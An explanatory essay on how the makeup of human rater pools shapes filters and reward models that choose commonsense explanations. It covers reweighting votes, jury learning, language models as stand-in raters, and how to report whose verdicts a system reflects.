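A chatbot does not always pick up the preferences of its reward model. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model that trained a chatbot called Starling to score countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched Americans' ratings of the same countries in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. But Starling itself barely shared these preferences, and ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral did.

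The researchers' explanation is that questions about countries were probably rare in the training prompts, so the reward model had little chance to influence the answers. A generator would therefore learn its raters' preferences mainly for the kinds of question it was trained on. A filter, by contrast, applies its learned preferences directly every time it selects an explanation.

### No direct test on explanations

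No published study appears to have tested an explanation-acceptability model on raters from a different population. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran a test with new raters, but drew them from the same pool. The more recent *ExCAM* (2026) covers a similar subject. It presents automatic measures that detect and explain cultural errors in text. Only four annotators rated the quality of the explanations, using 100 samples, 80 of them in English, and the study didn't compare groups of raters.

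The size of the effect for explanations is therefore unknown, because nobody has the acceptance rates that the formula needs.

### The base model's own leanings

Developers build filters and reward models from language models that have already learned from huge amounts of text. The leanings picked up from that text may matter more than the raters. Christian and colleagues compared reward models built on Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest.

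To test this, the researchers trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The difference in values shrank early in training and then levelled off. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even that many didn't close the gap between either family and models built on Qwen, a third family.

The GPT-3 filter for CommonsenseQA was trained on only 4,500 labelled explanations. That number isn't directly comparable to a count of preference pairs, but a filter trained on so little data could well keep much of its base model's tendencies. Changing the raters might then alter its choices less than the weighted average predicts, because the formula assumes enough votes to override those tendencies.

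This objection is a good reason not to attribute every tendency in a model to the raters. But it doesn't show that raters are unimportant, because the same preference data made the two model families more alike. The Gemma-based model began to score words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model did the same for "families". One-word answers about values are also very different from explanations of everyday facts.

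*CRISP* (2026) provides some evidence that preference data can matter more than model size. Its reward models, trained on preferences about what is appropriate in particular cultures, were better at choosing responses to cultural situations than much larger general-purpose reward models. The result held on a second benchmark, built by other researchers. But the training changed the subject matter as well as the standard of judgement, so the improvement can't be credited to a different set of raters.

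The model that writes the candidates can also introduce bias. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found varied preferences within every country. They also gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of people's preference scores. When the researchers trained models on PRISM's existing responses, standard methods failed to teach them preferences between secular and traditional values, or between self-expression and security. If GPT-3 never writes an explanation like Y, even a filter trained entirely by group B can't choose it.

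Deployed systems combine all these influences. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on behalf of users from ten countries. The questions covered ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries would suggest. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, while the advice for Japan was 0.43 points less individualist than the surveys would suggest.

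Other AI models scored the advice, and the study compares their scores with the survey answers as if both used the same scale. A chatbot that gave everyone the same advice, near the middle of the scale, would also look too individualist for Nigeria and not individualist enough for Japan. The study shows that advice and local opinion can differ widely, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the original training text, the raters or the principles a company wrote for its model.

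### When a narrow pool does no harm

The raters' identity doesn't matter when both groups accept an explanation equally often. The gap in the formula is then zero, and so is the error, even if one group casts every vote. Americans may therefore be good judges of, for example, an explanation of where to find an auditorium.

A filter chooses correctly under an even weaker condition, which is that both groups prefer explanation X to explanation Y. Any weighted average of their acceptance rates then also ranks X first, so a difference in the groups' thresholds for acceptance can't by itself make the filter choose Y.

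Narrow training data can help people outside the pool when everyone needs the same skill. Ryan and colleagues found that training chatbots mostly on English improved the chatbots' reading comprehension in most of nine languages and never significantly reduced it. Results were mixed on another test, which required finding the answer in a passage, and one chatbot trained on data that was 99.9% English got worse in six of the languages. Both tests have right answers, so they are more like judging whether an explanation is logically sound than whether it satisfies a reader.

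For commonsense explanations, the harm could be small. If the filter made the wrong choice for group B on 3% of questions, and each wrong choice lowered the group's acceptance by 35 points, as in the example of X and Y, the group's overall acceptance rate would fall by about one point. The harm would be greater in an app that taught newcomers about local habits, because far more questions would depend on customs.

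## Widening the pool or narrowing the claim

The obvious remedy for a narrow rater pool is to recruit more widely, but finding the right people is harder than paying them. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) paid the Chinese and Arab raters for *CARE* $18 an hour. At seven or eight seconds per explanation, that would come to about four cents a vote, the same rate as in the GPT-3 study. A developer who can't find the right raters can try to get more out of the votes already collected, use a language model to imitate the missing raters, or make a narrower claim.

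### Recruiting beyond the usual countries

Guo and colleagues wanted to improve how language models answer questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Native speakers, working in their own languages, collected 3,490 questions, partly from existing datasets. One question was whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. The speakers then rated answers from nine language models from 1 to 10 for how well they met local expectations.

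Training on these ratings usually helped more than training on general preference datasets with 3 to 17 times as many pairs. The largest gain was 29%, for a small Llama model whose average score on Chinese questions rose from 3.78 to 4.88. GPT-4o gave these scores, but its ratings correlated closely with those of native speakers (0.93). Models with little information about a culture barely improved. Mistral-7B, for example, went from 2.34 to 2.35 on the Japanese questions. Whoever supplied the votes, a filter built on such a model might not identify good explanations of Japanese customs.

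The pool was tiny, though. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people did most of the rating, and nine others rated a sample of the answers as a check. The Chinese and Arab raters were university students, and the Japanese raters had degrees and had spent time abroad. Agreement was very high, with alphas from 0.84 to 0.92, but Guo and colleagues had deliberately left out contentious topics. *CARE* is good evidence that local knowledge improves a model, but two students are too few to show what Arabs in general would accept.

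The study also suggests who should write and sort the questions. Native speakers could immediately answer 87% to 100% of the questions about social norms and everyday customs. On the same questions, the top Google results scored no more than 3 out of 10 on average, and searching in English worked better than searching in the local language. Guo and colleagues think this is because people seldom write down what everyone around them knows. A local rater may likewise not notice when an explanation skips a step, so it helps to include some people who have lived in more than one country.

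Crowdwork platforms can't always supply local raters. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to the values of five countries and wanted people there to evaluate the results. Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so they ran the evaluation only in India, Brazil and Japan. The 176 participants were disproportionately young and male, and given Prolific's rules on residence, some of the Indians and Brazilians may have been living abroad.

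Agarwal and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of this unrepresentative sample by asking raters which response was more typical of values in their country, not which one they preferred. That is reasonable for a study of national values, but in a study of acceptability it would replace raters' own verdicts with guesses about other people in their country. A well-educated rater in Harare may guess badly about people who left school at 14.

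Panel companies offer better coverage, usually at a higher price. YouGov, for example, supplied the national samples for the survey by Zhang and colleagues, including those in Brazil and India. Peters and Carman also recommend LabintheWild, a volunteer platform created to reduce reliance on WEIRD samples. Volunteers are probably better suited to casting 20 votes each in a comparison than to supplying thousands of training votes, which few people would do for free. Peters and Carman note that researchers may still need conventional recruitment to reach people without computers.

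They also argue that testing a product on a more varied sample may help it sell better, even in its home market, because many people in Western countries have family roots elsewhere.

### Weighting the votes already collected

Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. This requires only recording each rater's group, and it works well when every group has plenty of raters.

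Suppose a target population consists equally of groups A and B from the previous section. Group A accepts explanation X 90% of the time and Y 70% of the time, while group B accepts X 50% of the time and Y 85% of the time. Of 50 raters who judge both explanations, 47 belong to group A and three to group B. If the ratings are weighted to match the population, each rater from group B counts as much as 15.7 raters from group A.

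| | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptance in the target population | 70% | 77.5% |
| Average estimate without weights | 87.6% | 70.9% |
| Average estimate with weights | 70% | 77.5% |
| Standard error with weights | 15 points | 11 points |

The weighted estimates are right on average, but any single estimate may be far off. If one rater from group B changes their mind about X, the estimated acceptance of X moves by almost 17 points. By a standard formula, the 50 weighted raters provide only as much information as about 11 equally weighted ones.

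If the raters' votes on X and Y are independent, the weighted votes wrongly favour X about 31% of the time, compared with about 98% for the unweighted votes. With 30 raters from group B, the weighted votes would be wrong about 14% of the time.

Random errors partly cancel out over many questions, but the peculiarities of three raters do not. If all three happen to be strict, or graduates, weighting magnifies the resulting bias on every question. Weighting also can't represent a group that has no raters.

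The problem gets worse as the groups become more specific. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used ratings from 971 people whom they classified by gender, age, race and education. These categories allow 144 full combinations, which would average fewer than seven people each, and some would have none. The researchers therefore never combined more than two characteristics.

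A researcher with a large enough pool can instead balance the sample from the start. Agarwal and colleagues did this by selecting 100 respondents per country from an existing values survey to match the distribution of sex, age and education. This requires a pool much larger than the sample, which crowdwork platforms lack outside rich countries.

### Keeping groups and raters apart

If developers have enough raters from each group and record who cast each vote, they can train a model to predict each group's verdict separately, or even each rater's, instead of averaging the votes.

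Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed an influential way to do this in *Jury Learning*. They train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then allocates the seats on an imaginary jury, for instance seven to Americans and five to Nigerians. The system repeatedly draws juries of raters who fit this allocation and averages each jury's predicted verdicts. The result is the median of those averages, so a few unusual juries have little effect on it.

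With the invented acceptance rates above, a 12-member jury with eight members from group A would favour X, by 76.7% to 75%. Replacing one of those eight with a member of group B would make the jury favour Y, by 76.3% to 73.3%. The balance between groups on a jury is chosen openly, whereas in an ordinary dataset it depends on who happened to take the task.

The method can't supply people who are missing from the data. If a jury's Nigerian seats all draw on the same three raters, it has the same weakness as reweighting. The method also requires data on each rater's group, which the GPT-3 data don't include.

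Dividing the votes between groups leaves fewer votes for each, but a GPT-3 filter trained on one vote per explanation did nearly as well as one trained on three. The same 13,500 training votes could therefore train three filters, one for each of three groups, with each group casting one vote per explanation. This is only an inference, since all the votes in that comparison came from the same pool.

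#### Models of individual raters

Some evidence suggests that people have stable habits when they explain their judgements. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who had each labelled the same sentence pairs and explained their labels, in a task similar to SNLI. The researchers removed much of the information about the sentences, then trained a classifier to tell which of the four had written an explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time when given one label and explanation, and 96.4% of the time when 50 were averaged.

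The four differed in how long their explanations were, how they dealt with uncertainty and how strictly they checked for evidence. For one pair, the question was whether a man described as "a bad lot" must be dishonest. One person called this undetermined, explaining that bad people can be honest or dishonest. Another reader might consider this too literal. A few votes on separate items would not show whether such a difference was a habit or a momentary lapse.

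Chen and colleagues then tried to imitate each person with a small language model. With no examples, the model predicted the person's label 47.2% of the time. Adding a description of the person's habits and 50 examples to the prompt raised this to 54.5%, and training the model on the person's past answers raised it to 63.8%. Further training to prefer that person's explanation over someone else's for the same label didn't improve this figure, but it made the model's explanations more recognisably like the person's own.

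Even so, an AI judge matched single explanations to the right person only 32.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. It did much better (56%) on a second dataset, in which people judged how closely related two sentences were.

These models predict what explanation a person would write, not which ones that person would accept. They also need hundreds of examples and a separate set of trained parameters for each person. Each dataset had only four people, and a new rater would have no history to learn from. Chen and colleagues warn that such models could reveal sensitive traits, so developers should keep raters anonymous and obtain proper consent. For most developers, a group model is more practical.

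#### Models of countries

Dey, Joshi and colleagues (*PALMs*, 2026) trained separate models for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy on *Community Alignment*, a dataset of people's preferences between AI responses. They also had a language model write possible reasons for each person's choice, based on the person's demographic details and theories of personality, culture, values and morality. The country models learned to produce similar reasoning before predicting a choice.

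On a combined measure of personality, cultural norms, values and morality, these models matched people in each country better than the best alternative, by an average of 8.59%. The score for India rose from 0.646 to 0.738, where 1 is perfect, but the score for France rose only from 0.634 to 0.647.

In the more relevant test, the models had to predict which AI response a person would choose, using PRISM, a dataset they had not trained on. The Brazilian model was right 68.7% of the time and the Indian one 64.2%, against 63.5% and 59.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The improvement is useful, but the models still get about a third of the choices wrong.

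Dey and colleagues describe the invented reasons as plausible rationalisations rather than findings about what people thought. A language model that explains an Indian's choice from a demographic profile may well draw on stereotypes. The researchers also translated all the training data into English and treated each country as one population, and they acknowledge that both decisions lose information.

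Models trained for different countries can also end up similar. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to turn survey answers into about 500,000 preference examples from 20 countries, then trained models for five of those countries. Each model moved closer to its country's cultural profile, with errors falling by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. But the models preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries, or 30% with a different training method. A developer who built separate filters for Nigeria and the United States could therefore find that they nearly always chose the same explanation.

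### Language models as stand-ins

Researchers can ask a language model to rate thousands of explanations as if it were a rater from any country they choose, overnight and for very little money. How well this works depends on whose ratings the model reproduces.

An early test, *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), used the same kind of material as the GPT-3 study. It collected ratings of 3,500 explanations for two sets of commonsense questions, one of them CommonsenseQA. Five people judged each explanation on eight criteria. The best model, GPT-4o, had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the majority ratings. Across the criteria, the highest correlation for any model was 0.93, for whether an explanation contrasted the possible answers, and the lowest was 0.54, for whether it contained unnecessary information.

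Brassard and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace some of the raters. Ratings from two people and a model correlated with the original five-person majority at 0.83, compared with 0.89 for three people. Adding a model to three people slightly reduced the correlation. The researchers advised against replacing people completely, but thought models could be useful during development if people did the final testing.

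Today's models are much stronger, so these correlations are mainly of historical interest. But better models don't remove the limitation of comparing a model with 28 hand-picked workers on Mechanical Turk. A perfect score would have meant that the model had learned to agree with those workers, which wouldn't help a developer who wanted to know what people in Lagos think.

#### Asking the model to be someone else

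Developers have tried to solve this by putting the missing rater's characteristics in the prompt, which researchers call demographic prompting. Occhipinti and colleagues tested it on 23 models by having them predict ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They compared the distribution of each model's predicted ratings with the distribution of real ratings from each group.

Without any profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile improved nearly all the base models, which are not yet trained to follow instructions. On average it made little difference to the instruction-tuned models that people normally use as judges, though it helped for some groups and hurt for others. When researchers asked these models to judge offensiveness as a Black person, their ratings moved further from those of real Black raters, by the equivalent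 of one step on the five-point scale for about 30% of the ratings. The loss was larger for Black women.

The table shows why. It compares how far a group's average rating differed from everyone's average with how far the profile moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
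| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, White raters | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black raters, produced one for women that did not exist and got the direction wrong for Asian raters. Larger models were no easier to steer. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting is no substitute for recruiting people from those groups.

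Demographic prompting sometimes helps. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that four of five models predicted toxicity ratings better when the prompt included a few well-chosen characteristics. For Mistral, adding a person's LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised agreement from 0.276 to 0.323. But the strength of a characteristic's effect on human ratings didn't predict whether including it would help. Developers would have to test which characteristics help, and that requires ratings from real people in the group.

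Stating the user's country in the prompt also helped little. Agarwal and colleagues found that it reduced errors by 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these reductions was statistically significant.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models of the time 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They then instructed the models to answer as people in each of 15 countries would. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from real people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A better prompt reduced this to 1.94. On these figures, a developer who wanted to know what people in one country think would, on average, learn more from surveying people in another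 country than from asking a model to answer for the first.

In another test, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in different countries. It showed preferences when it had to choose, but chose "no preference" every time that option was offered. An acceptability vote also forces a choice, so a model's apparent national preferences in explanations might partly result from the yes-or-no format.

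None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may imitate groups better. The studies also measured survey answers and ratings of other kinds of text, not verdicts on explanations. Even with a better model, a developer would need votes from Lagos to check how well it imitates raters there. Language models are therefore more useful for supplementing a small set of local votes than for replacing it.

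### Saying whose verdict it is

A developer who can't widen the pool can at least describe it accurately in a few sentences, so that other people can judge whether the model suits their users.

A data statement is a standard description that researchers publish with a dataset. It records details such as where the texts came from, which variety of a language they use, and who wrote and labelled them. For acceptability judgements, it should also include the instructions, the screening rules, how many raters took part, how many votes each cast, and how many raters the researchers removed for disagreeing. If the raters consent, publishing their individual votes under anonymous codes lets others look for minority views that an aggregated label hides.

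A "constraints on generality" statement accompanies a study's conclusion rather than its dataset. Peters and Carman describe it as a statement in which researchers specify the population they studied and their reasons for believing that the sample represents that population or a wider one. If they have no such reasons, they can say so.

Consider the sentence "humans find these explanations acceptable". For the better GPT-3 filter on CommonsenseQA, an accurate version would be:

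All three raters marked the filter's chosen explanation as adequate for about 60% of 250 questions about daily life. They had to treat the answer being explained as correct. The raters came from a group of 17 experienced Mechanical Turk workers who had passed an exam in English. Only residents of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States could take part.

The new version specifies the pool, the question and the voting rule. It also includes the success rate, because without it a reader might think that raters accepted every explanation. An abstract has less room, but "explanations that three screened crowdworkers from English-speaking countries all accepted" is short enough to fit.

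In a constraints on generality statement, researchers could add that other experienced crowdworkers in the same countries would probably give similar verdicts, because seven new raters did so for SNLI. They should also say that there is no evidence about other populations and that verdicts seem most likely to differ on questions about local customs. This is more informative than a general warning that results may not generalise, because it shows other researchers which questions to test first.

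Peters and Carman also recommend reporting participants' cultural background, but not reducing it to one label. Researchers can ask separately about nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, home language and relevant attitudes, then use regression to see which best predicts people's responses. Home language might be a better predictor than nationality, for example.

The main objection is that accurate reporting does not help the people the model serves badly. A homework app in Lagos would choose the same explanations whether or not its documentation mentioned five English-speaking countries. Readers also tend to miss qualifications. The GPT-3 study put its qualification in the ethics statement, which a journalist or product manager is less likely to read than the abstract. The qualification therefore belongs in the sentence that makes the claim.

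### When the groups still disagree

Developers who know exactly which explanations each group accepts still have to choose which to show. They can follow the majority of their intended users, look for an explanation that every group accepts, or give different groups different explanations. The table applies these rules to the earlier example, assuming that 80% of users belong to group A.

| Rule | Explanation shown | Accepted by group A | Accepted by group B |
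|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the intended users | X for everyone | 90% | 50% |
| Do best by the less satisfied group | Y for everyone | 70% | 85% |
| Offer different explanations | X for group A, Y for group B | 90% | 85% |

#### Following the intended users

An explanation is for the people who will read it, so it makes sense to give their verdicts the most weight. A company that makes a homework app for Lagos has no reason to let crowdworkers in Ohio decide what its pupils see. In the example, the rule also selects the single explanation with the highest overall acceptance (82%, against 73% for Y).

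The harm falls on group B and can perpetuate itself. If dissatisfied people stop using the app, group B's share of users shrinks, and the developer has even less reason to consider its views.

Following users' judgements can also mean catering to their misconceptions. Summer is hot because the Earth's axis is tilted, but many people would accept the false explanation that the Earth is closer to the Sun then. The true explanation takes more effort to follow, so raters might well prefer the false one. A developer should check explanations for accuracy first and let raters choose only among the correct ones.

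Values are harder to check than facts. Agarwal and colleagues found that their country models barely changed on gender equality. They suggest that matching some countries more closely might have required less egalitarian answers than the models' safety training allows. They deliberately kept such views in their dataset, including the opinions that bribery can be justified and that men have more right to a job than women. If raters in one country preferred the explanation that a woman stayed at home because childcare is women's work, their ratings would accurately record that preference. A developer could reasonably refuse to show that explanation, but would then be overruling the people whose judgement the filter is supposed to predict.

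#### Acceptance in every group

Showing everyone the same explanation is fair in an obvious way, and the system doesn't need to know who is reading. This suits textbooks and public notices, which have one text for all readers. Often an explanation's only fault is missing background. If the Black Friday explanation said that shops in the United States cut their prices sharply on that day, readers elsewhere could follow it, and Americans would lose only a few seconds reading the addition.

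The rule gets more demanding with every added group. If ten groups each accepted 90% of explanations, and their verdicts were independent, only about 35% of explanations would satisfy all ten. Real groups agree more than that, but estimating ten acceptance rates still takes ten sets of raters, and random errors in a small group's ratings can cause a good explanation to be rejected. The explanations that pass may be bland, or so full of background that nobody likes them much. In the example, group A's acceptance drops by 20 points so that group B's can rise by 35, which perhaps nobody in group A would consider a good trade.

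The developer can instead set a minimum and show nothing if no explanation reaches it in every group. With a minimum of 75%, neither X nor Y would qualify. A minimum is sensible where a bad explanation could do harm, but a pupil with a homework question would probably prefer an imperfect explanation to none.

#### Different explanations for different readers

In the example, both groups get the best result when each has its own explanation. A good teacher similarly chooses examples that a particular class will recognise.

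It is hard to decide which explanation a particular reader should get. Nationality is easy to guess from an internet address, but it is a poor guide to what someone knows or likes. A Nigerian who studied in Chicago doesn't need Black Friday explained, and may find the explanation patronising. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a model risks stereotyping users if it treats them all as typical of their country, but misses real variation if it ignores differences between countries.

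It would be better to adapt to what readers say they want or know. An app could show the short explanation with a button for more background, or ask whether the reader has heard of Black Friday. That works for gaps in knowledge and doesn't require guessing anyone's nationality. It works less well for differences in taste, because few people could say whether they prefer explanations based on character or on circumstances. The developer could show readers two explanations and let them pick one, though readers in a hurry may take whichever comes first.

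Separate explanations are also harder to check. With ten versions of every explanation, a factual error in one may go unnoticed for longer, and two pupils in the same class could receive different reasons for the same answer without knowing it.
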